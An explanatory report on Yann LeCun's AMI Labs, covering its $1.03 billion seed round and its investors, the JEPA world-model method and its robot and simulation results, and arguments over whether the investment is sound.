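# The funding of Yann LeCun's AMI Labs, 2025–2026

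## From €500 million sought to $1.03 billion raised: the round and its investors

Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs, or AMI) is an AI research company in Paris. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, co-founded it in December 2025 and is its executive chairman. On 10 March 2026, AMI, which had no product or revenue, announced that it had raised $1.03 billion (about €890 million) in a seed round. A seed round is a company's first substantial sale of shares to outside investors, and most raise a few million dollars. AMI plans to spend the money on "world models", AI systems that predict how a situation will change, including in response to actions, so that a machine can plan. LeCun sees them as the way to move beyond large language models (LLMs), which learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text and are used in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

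### LeCun and his exit from Meta

LeCun became known in the late 1980s for the convolutional neural network, a design for recognising images that phone cameras and medical scanners still use. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning. In 2013 he joined Facebook, now Meta, to found its research lab, Facebook AI Research (FAIR). He spent five years as the lab's founding director and seven as chief AI scientist, according to Smith (2025) in *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation*. He is also a professor at New York University. He has persistently dissented from prevailing views in AI, saying on a podcast in 2025, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that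 he is the only one of the three laureates who is not deeply concerned about AI's risks.

LeCun's position at Meta changed in June 2025, when the company regrouped its AI work in a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, the former chief executive of Scale AI, according to a Cyprus Mail article based on Reuters reporting. Wang's brief was to build stronger LLMs. At a Paris conference in July 2026, LeCun gave a mild account of what followed. In The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026), he credits Mark Zuckerberg and Meta's technology chief with backing his research, and blames the company's direction: Meta spent 2025 trying to catch up with rivals on LLMs, in the belief that scale alone would deliver human-level AI. He added that the nearest uses for world models are in factories, engines and other complex machinery, while Meta's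 business is connecting people. O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand, in *La Machine #67*, write more bluntly of growing disagreements over strategy.

LeCun confirmed on 18 November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, and he left at the end of the year. Smith reported in December that Meta would not invest in the new company but that the two companies planned a partnership. In March 2026, LeCun told Reuters that he was talking with Meta about using AMI's technology in its Ray-Ban smart glasses, which he called "probably one of the shorter term potential applications".

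Alexandre LeBrun, rather than LeCun, became chief executive. LeBrun is a French entrepreneur who had sold one company to Nuance and another, Wit.ai, to Facebook, and was then running Nabla, which makes AI assistants for doctors. Nabla's board agreed to let him go in return for "privileged access" to AMI's models, according to *Who's behind AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's 'world model' startup*, and he remains Nabla's chairman and chief AI scientist. Most of the other leaders also came from Meta. Laurent Solly, Meta's former vice president for Europe, is chief operating officer, Pascale Fung is chief research and innovation officer, and Michael Rabbat runs the work on world models. Saining Xie, the chief science officer, came from Google DeepMind. AMI opened with about a dozen employees and offices in Paris, New York, Montreal and Singapore.

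### The sums reported, December to March

The *Financial Times* published the first figures on 18 December 2025. Kachwala, relaying them for Reuters the same day, wrote that LeCun was in early talks to raise €500 million ($586 million) at a valuation of about €3 billion. The valuation came from unnamed people close to the deal. The news site Sifted also reported on a leaked pitch deck in which AMI Labs (2025) told investors, "We're raising a 500m€ round".

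A third number, a valuation of more than $5 billion, has circulated since then and is best ignored. It appears in the headline of TechCrunch's 19 December article, *Yann LeCun confirms his new 'world model' startup, reportedly seeks $5B+ valuation* (Bort, 2025), but the text does not support it. Bort reports a valuation of €3 billion, or about $3.5 billion. Even adding the €500 million sought brings the total to only roughly $4.1 billion.

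The round closed at a much larger size. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026), published on the day of the announcement, gives $1.03 billion raised at a valuation of $3.5 billion, "not including dollars raised". Those last words matter for the arithmetic. Investors call the agreed value of a company before their money arrives its pre-money valuation; the post-money valuation adds the new money. AMI's post-money valuation was therefore

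3.5 + 1.03 = $4.53 billion,

and the new investors' share of the company was 1.03 ÷ 4.53, or about 23%, if all the money bought new shares.

The French Tech Journal's *AMI*, a March 2026 analysis of company filings, puts the round at about 94% full and attributes the shortfall "most likely" to "technical reasons". If that percentage applies to the announced $1.03 billion, AMI Labs received about $970 million and the new investors' stake falls to just under 22%. According to the same analysis, investors got standard protections and the founders kept strong control of the company.

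It is hard to determine how much AMI's valuation changed between December and March because the December reports did not specify whether €3 billion was pre-money or post-money. The table shows the change under both readings, with the final valuation converted at about $1.16 to the euro, the exchange rate implied by the announcement.

| | Money raised | Pre-money | Post-money | New investors' share |
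|---|---|---|---|---|
| December plan, if €3 billion was pre-money | €500 million | €3.0 billion | €3.5 billion | 14% |
| December plan, if €3 billion was post-money | €500 million | €2.5 billion | €3.0 billion | 17% |
| March close | €890 million | €3.0 billion | €3.9 billion | 23% |

The round grew by 78%, somewhat short of the doubling that O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand describe. On the first reading the price did not change, and on the second it rose by about a fifth. Either way, AMI met the extra demand mainly by selling a larger stake rather than by raising the price. That is unusual for a company in a strong bargaining position, but understandable for founders who expect years of research before any sales, because the extra cash delays their next fundraising.

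The French Tech Journal also found that AMI closed the fundraising in two and a half weeks. This presumably refers to the formal stage, since LeCun was already in talks by mid-December, almost twelve weeks before the announcement, and at least one individual investor says he invested in January.

### Who paid

The French Tech Journal's *AMI Labs*, an online tracker, lists 71 AMI backers: 11 companies and institutions, 22 venture capital firms and 38 individuals. The number of separate investments is probably lower, since Jeff Bezos appears both in person and through his investment office, and several fund partners appear alongside their funds. The main backers fall into four groups.

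| Kind of investor | Names |
|---|---|
| Co-leads | Cathay Innovation (offices in Paris and elsewhere), Greycroft (New York), Hiro Capital (London and Luxembourg), HV Capital (Munich), Bezos Expeditions (Jeff Bezos's investment office) |
| Industrial and technology companies | Nvidia (AI chips), Samsung (electronics), Toyota Ventures (cars and robotics), Sea (the Singaporean owner of the Shopee shopping site), Groupe Industriel Marcel Dassault (aviation and defence), Association Familiale Mulliez (the family holding behind Auchan and Decathlon), Publicis Groupe (advertising) |
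| State-linked investors | Temasek (Singapore), Bpifrance Digital Venture (a fund of France's public investment bank) |
| Individuals | Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google), Mark Cuban (entrepreneur), Xavier Niel (founder of the French telecoms group Iliad), Jim Breyer (an early Facebook investor), Tim Berners-Lee (inventor of the World Wide Web) and Rosemary Berners-Lee |

LeCun told journalists that there was enough interest for AMI to choose its investors, according to The Next Web's *Yann LeCun just raised $1bn* (2026). The list of investors suggests some selection. LeCun has named manufacturers, carmakers, aerospace companies and drug makers as the first customers he wants, and Toyota, Samsung and Dassault all work in or near those industries. Industrial shareholders can supply data and a place to test a system as well as money. But none of the three has announced such an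 arrangement with AMI, and owning shares does not commit them to buy its products.

Prior relationships also help explain the list of investors. Three of the five co-leads had ties to one or both of the founders before the round began. HV Capital and Cathay Innovation had backed Nabla, LeBrun's previous company, in which LeCun holds shares, and LeCun is an adviser to Hiro Capital. Among the other participants, Alpha Intelligence Capital has both LeCun and Fung as advisers, and the partner who invested for the London firm 20VC met LeBrun about twenty years ago. The head of AMI's Singapore office used to be a principal research scientist at Sea. Such ties are often part of venture capital, and investors who have watched a founder for years know things that strangers don't. But these ties make the length of the list a poor measure of how many outsiders examined the technology and were persuaded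 by it.

### Why they say they paid

Of the co-leads, Greycroft explained its investment most fully. In *Investing in AMI*, Settle and Deveney (2026) argue that much of the real world does not behave like language, because readings from cameras and sensors are continuous and noisy, and that a system working among moving things needs memory, a grasp of cause and effect, and the ability to plan as conditions change. They expect uses in industrial systems, robotics and manufacturing. They say that their conviction, as with any startup, came from the team, and they single out LeBrun for his "commercial discipline" in turning research into working systems. Dana Settle now sits on AMI's board.

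HV Capital, the Munich co-lead, emphasized Europe more. In its *World Models*, the partner Alexander Joël-Carbonell calls the technology Europe's chance to counterbalance the United States and Asia, and says that world models "feel like a predominantly European phenomenon". That is a stretch, since World Labs, the American company of the researcher Fei-Fei Li, raised $230 million for world models in 2024, and the London-based but American-owned Google DeepMind builds them too. He also argues that AMI's researchers came for the work, which he infers from the excellent pay they gave up at OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook. C4 Ventures, a much smaller participant, also mentions strengthening Europe's role in AI.

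The Seoul venture firm SBVA (2026), formerly SoftBank Ventures Asia, had a more practical reason to invest. It committed €30 million, about 3.4% of the round, and is the only investor whose contribution is publicly known. The money came from three funds, including a new one whose investors include the retailer Coupang and the industrial group Doosan. SBVA wants to introduce AMI to large Asian companies for trial projects, and to give the Korean robotics and manufacturing startups in its portfolio early use of AMI's models. LeCun, for his part, told Singapore's economic development agency, the EDB, that the money from Temasek and Sea was important to him because AMI has partners in Singapore and can recruit there.

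All of these statements come from shareholders, who want the company's value to rise. None of the three longer ones, from Greycroft, HV Capital and SBVA, contains a revenue forecast or cites an experiment. The statements are evidence of what the investors hoped for and how much importance they gave to LeCun and his colleagues, but they provide very little evidence about whether the method works.

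The co-leads have not disclosed how much each of them invested. If the five had split the whole round evenly, each would have paid about $206 million. That is roughly a tenth of the $2 billion or so that Greycroft manages, a large amount for one firm to put into a company without a product. The co-leads probably invested unequal amounts, or the other participants contributed more than their billing suggests. The founders have also not published how they divided their own shares.

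### From March to December 2026

When it was announced, AMI's seed round was the largest any European company had raised. Oreskovic (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, notes in *Meta's ex AI boss is convinced his former employer is betting on...* that it was second worldwide to the $2 billion raised in June 2025 by Thinking Machines Lab, the company of former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati. The European record lasted seven weeks. On 27 April, Muvija M reported for Reuters that Ineffable Intelligence, a British company founded by former DeepMind researcher David Silver, had raised $1.1 billion, and in September Fortune (2026) still ranked that round as Europe's largest. In early December, Discovery Loop, a startup led by Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean, raised a $1.2 billion seed round, according to *Startups* on AIAIAI.FYI, a news aggregator that cites the *Financial Times*,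 so AMI's round now ranks no higher than fourth worldwide.

LeCun also began investing on the side. On 10 July a new venture firm, Extelligence Invest, presented him as one of two "non-managing" partners. Within about eight hours, its website was gone, LeCun had withdrawn and the firm had scrapped the fund, citing undisclosed "exclusive relationships" with other funds (Dina, 2026, *Yann LeCun's VC fund Extelligence collapses in hours*). On 5 August he joined 224 Ventures, which makes investments of $1 million to $5 million in young AI companies and had more than $100 million under management (Stanciuc, 2026, *Yann LeCun's second attempt at a VC fund lands with $100M*). One of his partners there, Oriol Vinyals, is also a co-founder of Discovery Loop.

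By early December 2026, no second funding round, leadership change or commercial partner other than Nabla had become public. LeCun was still speaking for AMI in the autumn, when Forlini met him near its New York office. The lack of news is roughly in line with what he told journalists in March, that AMI would spend its whole first year on research and development.

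## What AMI plans to build and what its method has shown

AMI Labs says on its website that it aims to build AI systems that understand the real world, have persistent memory, can reason and plan, and are "controllable and safe". It lists industrial process control, automation, wearable devices, robotics and healthcare as the main uses.

The plan goes back to "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence", a position paper LeCun published in 2022 while at Meta. He proposed a machine with six parts. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, a world model predicts how that state will change, and a cost module scores how undesirable each outcome would be. A short-term memory holds recent and predicted states, an actor proposes actions, and a configurator adjusts the other five parts to the task.

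Experiments since then have mostly concerned the world model, and memory is less developed. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) points out that LeCun's design keeps facts either in the world model's weights, which must be retrained to update them, or in a short-term buffer, which loses them when it empties. Neither is the persistent memory that AMI promises, so the company will have to add something to the 2022 design.

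### Predicting a summary instead of a picture

LeCun's design for the world model is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. Take a camera frame x that shows a robot arm beside a cup, and a frame y from a moment later, after the arm has made a movement a. Training then runs as follows:

1. An encoder turns x into a representation, E(x), which is a list of numbers.
2. An encoder turns y into a representation, E(y), in the same way.
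3. A predictor takes E(x) and the action a, and produces a guess at E(y).
4. Training adjusts the networks to shrink the distance between the guess and E(y).

In symbols, with P for the predictor, the quantity to shrink is

error = ‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖².

Nobody has to label the frames, because the later frame supplies the answer.

A generative model has to produce frame y itself, pixel by pixel. In *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), each frame had 150,528 numbers (224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each), which the encoder reduced to 192. Many of the discarded numbers describe things that no model could predict. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the exact position of every blade of grass in a field. A generative model uses capacity on such details, while a JEPA can ignore them. But the encoder may also drop something the task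 needs, since the error above does not reward keeping details that are hard to predict.

### Collapse and its remedies

Taken to the extreme, this freedom to ignore things makes the model useless. Suppose each representation is a single number. If a useful encoder gives 0.3 for the first frame and 0.5 for the second, and the predictor predicts 0.4 for the second, the error is (0.4 − 0.5)² = 0.01. If another encoder outputs 0 for every frame and its predictor always predicts 0, the error is 0. Training to minimize error therefore favors the second encoder, even though it cannot tell a cup from an empty table. Researchers call this collapse, and much of the work on JEPA has gone into preventing it.

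To prevent collapse, V-JEPA 2 takes its training targets from a second encoder, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the first one's and are not trained directly. This common remedy works in practice, but theorists only partly understand why. DINO-WM, another world model, uses a frozen encoder that other researchers had already trained on about 124 million images. A frozen encoder cannot collapse, but it can't adapt to the new task either. A third model, PLDM, adds penalties for representations that vary too little or repeat the same information. Its training objective has seven terms, which researchers must balance by hand.

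Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, replaced these devices with a single penalty called SIGReg. It pushes the representations towards an isotropic Gaussian distribution, a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. Checking this directly is hard when there are hundreds of dimensions, so SIGReg projects the representations onto many random lines and compares the result on each line with a standard bell curve. An encoder that always outputs 0 produces a spike on every line and gets a heavy penalty. The full objective is

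loss = error + λ × SIGReg,

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. With λ = 0.1, the value in LeWorldModel, suppose that the penalty is 1 for the collapsed encoder above and 0.1 for the useful one. The collapsed encoder's loss is 0 + 0.1 = 0.1 and the useful encoder's is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, so training now prefers the useful one.

Balestriero and LeCun justified this shape by proving that, for several simple ways of reading information out of a representation, the isotropic Gaussian gives the lowest expected error when the later task is unknown. In their tests, the method trained stably on more than 60 network designs. On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, a simple classifier on top of a frozen LeJEPA encoder reached 79% accuracy. These tests covered image recognition but not planning.

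### Planning with costs and guardrails

To plan, the system generates several sequences of actions, uses the predictor to predict the outcome of each, and scores those outcomes. LeWorldModel scores them by the distance between the predicted final representation and the representation of a goal image. The planner draws 300 random action sequences, keeps the 30 whose predicted outcomes are closest to the goal, draws 300 more that resemble those, and repeats this up to 30 times. The machine carries out all or part of the best plan, then takes a new observation and replans.

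LeCun's design adds guardrails, which are fixed costs or constraints that apply to every task. Suppose a robot arm has to bring a cup to a shelf while a person stands at the table. The goal cost is the predicted distance in centimetres between the cup and the shelf at the end of the plan. A guardrail adds 100 to the cost of any plan in which the arm comes within 30 cm of the person.

| Plan | Goal cost | Closest approach to the person | Guardrail cost | Total |
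|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across the table | 2 | 10 cm | 100 | 102 |
| Around the person | 5 | 45 cm | 0 | 5 |
| Stay still | 60 | 80 cm | 0 | 60 |

The guardrail makes the arm go around the person instead of straight across, so it ends in a slightly worse position. An engineer could add or change this rule without retraining the world model. But the rule applies to the predicted distance, so the guardrail does nothing if the model predicts that the arm will pass 45 cm from the person and it actually passes at 10 cm.

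The planning formulas in V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel contain only a term for reaching the goal. The V-JEPA 2 team did limit each movement to about 13 cm, but because larger movements were rare in the training data. The two papers' results are therefore evidence about planning and do not support the "controllable and safe" part of AMI's pitch.

### V-JEPA 2 on real robots

V-JEPA 2 is the strongest demonstration of the method on physical machines. Assran and colleagues trained an encoder with about a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video, by hiding parts of each clip and having the model predict the representations of the hidden parts. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video from remotely operated robot arms and the arms' recorded movements. They ran the system without further training on arms in two laboratories that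 were absent from the training data.

They compared it with Octo, a model that learns to imitate recorded robot actions. Octo had trained on over a million robot recordings before the team fine-tuned it on the same collection of arm videos. Each model attempted each task ten times in each laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
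| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

These rates are rough because each is based on 20 attempts. For 16 successes, for example, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. The system did better at picking up and placing a cup than at grasping alone, even though the longer task includes a grasp. This may be due to chance or to the extra help the system got in the longer task, for which the researchers supplied pictures of two intermediate steps. Most of the gaps between V-JEPA 2 and Octo are still too wide for chance to explain.

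A second comparison is directly relevant to LeCun's argument against predicting pixels. In one of the laboratories, the team also planned with Cosmos, a model that generates video. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, against 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and considered only a tenth as many candidates, so it was about 150 times slower per candidate. With Cosmos, the robot never picked up and placed either object, while with V-JEPA 2 it succeeded in 80% of attempts with the cup and 50% with the box. These results are good evidence that planning on representations takes less computation, but weaker evidence that it produces better plans, because Cosmos had fewer candidates to choose from and the V-JEPA 2 team had itself adapted Cosmos to a use that its makers had only proposed.

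Even 16 seconds per action is slow for a factory. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. They had to give the robot its goals as photographs, including photographs of intermediate steps, so the robot did only part of the planning itself. Prediction errors build up over longer plans, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length.

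### The 2026 papers: a proof and some weak points

LeWorldModel, from March 2026, applied SIGReg to planning. It has 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics processor in a few hours. Maes and colleagues tested it on four simulated tasks. It beat PLDM and DINO-WM at pushing a T-shaped block into place and at positioning a two-jointed arm. DINO-WM did slightly better at moving a cube in three dimensions, and both other models did better on the simplest task, moving a dot between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suggest that the rooms contain too little variety for the model's representations to match the many-dimensional bell curve that SIGReg calls for. LeWorldModel planned in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM.

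Maes and colleagues also checked what the representation contained. A linear readout recovered the position of the robot's gripper almost perfectly (correlation 0.99) but barely recovered its rotation (0.12). DINO-WM's much larger encoder reached 0.83 on rotation, so the small encoder had dropped a detail that many real jobs would need. The goals were also close, typically 25 time steps further along a recorded run, and they list short planning horizons first among the method's limitations.

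Two more papers followed in late May. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) presented them as proof that JEPA's training target is right and evidence that current models are brittle. Both descriptions need some qualification.

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) considers a world in which a camera scrambles hidden variables, such as an object's position and speed, into images. It proves that an encoder that sees only the images will recover the variables, up to a rotation, if they are independent, follow bell curves and drift at random from one moment to the next. Training rewards representations that agree between successive moments, and any distortion of a variable reduces that agreement. If a variable's correlation from one moment to the next is 0.9, a faithful copy of it also has a correlation of 0.9, but a purely quadratic distortion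 has 0.9² = 0.81 and a cubic one 0.9³ = 0.73. The proof checker Lean verified the argument, taking some standard lemmas as given.

They also proved a converse: within a broad class of such worlds, the guarantee holds only if the hidden variables are Gaussian. In a simulation of a two-jointed arm, the encoder accounted for 95% of the variation in the joint angles when the researchers drew the arm's poses from a Gaussian distribution, but never more than 50% when they used recordings of the arm pursuing goals. They advise collecting data through something close to random exploration. That is feasible for an arm in a laboratory but not for an aircraft engine in service, and the industrial data that AMI wants to learn from comes mostly from machines in normal operation.

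Klindt and colleagues also showed that planning on the recovered variables gives the same plans as planning on the true ones, provided that rotating the variables does not change the cost function. Distance to a goal meets this condition, but a guardrail on one quantity, such as the distance to a person, does not. To use such a guardrail, engineers would first have to find where the representation stores that quantity, which normally takes labelled examples.

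In November, Das and Chaudhari (2026) challenged the Gaussian target in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*. They found that SIGReg does not achieve the Gaussian shape in practice, and argued that it conflicts with the other half of the objective. Their looser penalty matched LeJEPA's accuracy on ImageNet in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data. These results weaken the May guarantee but do not cancel it, since Klindt and colleagues had shown that the encoder's errors grow gradually when training meets the target only approximately. The replacement is another penalty for the same kind of model, so the dispute is over one component of JEPA, not the general approach.

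The other May paper, *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), mainly presents a software platform. In it, the lead researchers behind LeWorldModel and ten colleagues argue that standard tests resemble the training data too closely, so a model can score well by exploiting coincidences. Their platform lets researchers change colours, lighting, shapes, weights or friction and see whether a model still works. An August paper, *Flow-JEPA* (2026), illustrates the weakness and a way to reduce it. After the researchers disturbed the images, LeWorldModel failed to reach a target that their modified version still reached, and the modified version generally kept its advantage as the disturbance grew. Some researchers are also returning to physical machines. *LeWAM* (2026), an October paper, includes a study on a robot.

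### Whose results these are

None of the main results comes from AMI. V-JEPA 2 came from Meta and the Quebec AI institute Mila, and LeJEPA came from Meta, Brown University and New York University. The French Tech Journal lists LeWorldModel under AMI, but the paper lists affiliations with Mila, the University of Montreal, New York University, Brown and Samsung's AI lab SAIL. The two May papers also come from outside AMI.

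This research is connected to AMI through the people who did it. LeCun is a co-author of all five papers, and AMI's Michael Rabbat was a core member of the V-JEPA 2 team. The results can reasonably be read as evidence about AMI's chosen method and the skill of some of its leaders, but they do not show how much progress the company has made since it raised its money.

### From models to products

Nabla is AMI's first partner, and LeCun has named Toyota and Samsung as prospective ones. AMI's example of an industrial use is a model of an aircraft engine. In JEPA's terms, *x* would be the engine's current sensor readings, *a* would be a change in its settings, and *y* would be the readings some time later. A planner could then search for settings that save fuel, with a guardrail to exclude any predicted to cause a dangerous temperature. AMI's long-term goal is a "universal world model" that would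 serve many industries, so it would not have to build a new model for each machine.

In March 2026, LeCun said that AMI would release its first models quickly, but the company expects to need years of research before it has a mature product. A research team can train a model like LeWorldModel in an afternoon and publish it the same week. A product takes longer because a customer such as an engine manufacturer needs a model that stays accurate when a sensor drifts or a part wears out, and will want long trials before trusting its advice. The experiments on disturbed images suggest that most of the work will be in making models reliable under such conditions.

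AMI also says that it will work with other researchers "via open publications and open source", which doesn't specify how much it will release. Nabla's privileged access would have little value if AMI published every trained model at once, so the company will presumably withhold or at least delay some releases.

As of early December 2026, AMI does not appear to have released a product or a model of its own. In September, Rabbat told a conference that AMI was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss product plans in public, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

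## Whether AMI is a sound investment: the arguments and the evidence

AMI has no sales, so an investor has to judge whether LLMs will fall short in the physical world, whether LeCun's method will do better there, and whether AMI would be the company to profit. People who disagree about the investment usually disagree about one of these questions.

### Three views of the bet

LeCun, LeBrun and their backers hold that LLMs will not reach human-level intelligence and that markets have priced almost everything as if they will. In January, LeCun warned in *The New York Times* that the industry was heading toward a "dead end" (NYU, 2026). *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI* (ABC News, 2026) reports that investors are committing trillions of dollars to LLM developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. A stake in a different method is therefore one of the few AI investments that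 should gain if LLMs stall. In an April lecture, LeCun also pointed to video, audio and scientific data as training material that LLM developers tend to ignore (Brown University, 2026). The investment can be sound even if LLMs remain useful, as long as other investors underrate the chance that machines will learn to handle physical objects in some other way.

Proponents of LLMs expect these models, and the agents built on them, to learn to handle the physical world too. *Training on massive amounts of text offsets lack of exposure*, a DeepLearning.AI article, points out that GPT-3 trained on about 500 billion words, some 5,000 times what a child might hear by the age of ten, and that billions of people wrote those words from experience. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) adds that a software agent can learn cause and effect without a body, as long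 as it acts in an environment with consistent rules and gets feedback. One example is an agent that roams the internet, writes its own tools and works out which of its services earn the most money. On this view, a robot is one more tool for an LLM to operate, and AMI is spending a billion dollars on a problem that larger labs will solve as they improve their LLMs. But the paper also allows that physical intuition may need a body. It denies only that intelligence needs physical intuition, which a company that wants to sell to factories and robot makers does need.

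A third group accepts most of what LeCun says about world models but doubts the company. *From Words to Worlds* (Shimel, 2026) lists Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Meta, Waymo, Runway and World Labs among the companies building them. Google owns YouTube, designs its own chips and can fund research from its profits indefinitely. AMI opened with about a dozen employees, and the JEPA papers are public, so a richer company could adopt the method as soon as it looked likely to succeed. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, sees timing as the main constraint because AMI is not seeking revenue soon and its seed money must last until customers will pay.

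### How much a four-year-old sees

LeCun's favourite argument against LLMs compares their training text with what a small child sees. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 megabytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

According to Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, that is about the size of the text used to train a modern LLM, which LeCun says would take a person some 400,000 years to read. The figures are consistent, since someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about 17.5 trillion words in that time, or about 10¹⁴ bytes at six bytes a word.

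In a Harvard talk in March 2024, LeCun (2024) made the stronger claim that the child had seen 50 times more data than an LLM, based on 20 megabytes a second through the optic nerves and 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text. His estimate for the eye has since fallen tenfold and the text has grown fivefold, which eliminates the difference. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, a commentary on a podcast he recorded in March 2024, had questioned the 20-megabyte rate, citing an online estimate equivalent to about 2 megabytes a second. His argument now is that the child and the LLM take in similar amounts of raw data but learn different skills.

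Even that comparison has problems, because video repeats itself. A child who stares at a wall for a minute receives 120 megabytes and learns almost nothing after the first second. In the interview, Lex Fridman suggested to LeCun that language is already highly compressed and holds more information per byte (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). LeCun accepts that video is more redundant but replies that self-supervised learning needs redundancy (Le, 2025, *Model Distillation*). He is right about the learning. A model that predicts hidden parts of a scene from visible parts can succeed only if the parts are related, and pure noise, which has no redundancy, would teach it nothing. But redundancy also makes the byte count nearly meaningless, since repeated frames add bytes much faster than they add knowledge.

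Blind children also pose a difficulty for the argument, because they learn about gravity, solid objects and other people without any of the 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data. LeCun has partly answered this by saying that touch has a bandwidth similar to vision's, so a blind child still receives a great deal of sensory data. Children may therefore need contact with the world to learn these things, though they evidently don't need vision.

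The most awkward evidence comes from LeCun's own research. V-JEPA 2 trained on more than a million hours of video, over 60 times a four-year-old's waking life, yet the robot it controlled grasped a box in only a quarter of attempts. A lack of data does not explain that result. LeCun also noted on his 2024 slide that people upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube every 30 minutes. That supply helps the case for world models, but it especially favors Google, which owns YouTube. LLM developers also no longer train on text alone, so his argument about the limits of text applies less and less to the models they sell.

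### LeCun's predictions against the evidence of late 2026

In the 2024 interview LeCun said that LLMs could reason, plan, remember and understand the physical world either not at all or "in a very primitive way", and that they "certainly can't plan". Part of his case was an argument about accumulating errors. LLMs write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the errors are independent, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability

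(1 − e)ⁿ.

If each token has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong (e = 0.001), the chance of an answer with no errors is 90% for 100 tokens, 37% for 1,000 and less than 0.01% for 10,000, so LLMs should almost always fail at long tasks. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption", and it has turned out to be wrong for agents, because an agent that writes faulty code can run it, read the error message and fix the fault. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reported that public models now complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The prediction that LLMs could not plan has therefore failed for tasks of this kind, which are largely in software and have checkable answers.

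Recent evidence also counts against the idea that LLMs mainly get better at retrieval. LeCun told Gamble that LLMs look smarter over time because they become familiar with the kinds of questions people ask. While he was still at Meta, the Big Technology Podcast asked him why generative AI had absorbed the world's knowledge but made no discoveries. AI models have since solved open problems, whose answers they could not have looked up. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted two standard assumptions of theoretical computer science with a proof produced by an internal Anthropic model. The following month, OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026), calls the two big open problems in optimization.

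LeCun still has a narrower claim, that scaling LLMs alone, or training on text alone, will not produce human-level AI. Today's best systems also practise on problems with checkable answers and use tools, so he can fairly say that scale alone did not get them here. But if developers can keep adding the missing pieces to LLMs, then LLMs are not a "dead end".

LeCun's claims about the physical world have held up far better. He often points out that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, and that a ten-year-old can clear a table and fill a dishwasher after seeing it done once. Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that makes AI software for robots, opened its models to outside developers in October 2026. It wrote then that robotic construction, surgery and warehouse automation each require "an entire company" (Dina, 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue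 yet*), although it would have had good reason to say such problems were nearly solved.

### Why mathematics and code do not settle robotics

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. The proofs and METR's longest tasks are verifiable. Robotics is harder to classify, because it is easy to check whether a cup has reached the shelf, but each attempt takes time and can break something. A computer can check a million attempted proofs without breaking anything, while a robot arm making one attempt a minute needs almost two years to make a million. Martial Hebert, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Associated Press that picking up a cup involves the geometry of the scene, the motion of the hand and the physical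 contact, which he considers much more complex than predicting the next word.

A good enough simulator would remove most of that cost. According to *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #5*, world models matter to roboticists because they promise cheap and plentiful practice data. LLM progress helps LeCun's case in one respect, because training by trial and error has worked extremely well where trials are easy to run in large numbers, and an accurate world model would make this possible for physical tasks too.

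That world model doesn't have to be a JEPA. LeCun said in 2024 that attempts to learn good representations by generating video had been "a complete failure", and he advised anyone interested in human-level AI to abandon generative models. Other startups still use them. General Intuition, based in New York, trains agents on first-person clips from video games, and two of its founders developed a model that predicts future video frames directly, according to *Game-clip AI startup General Intuition in talks to raise $300M* (Riley, 2026). World Labs generates three-dimensional scenes out of millions of tiny particles, a method that VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world* contrasts with AMI's. The test in which V-JEPA 2 planned much faster than Cosmos favours LeCun's approach for controlling a robot, but one comparison by the method's own developers isn't enough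 to show which approach is better.

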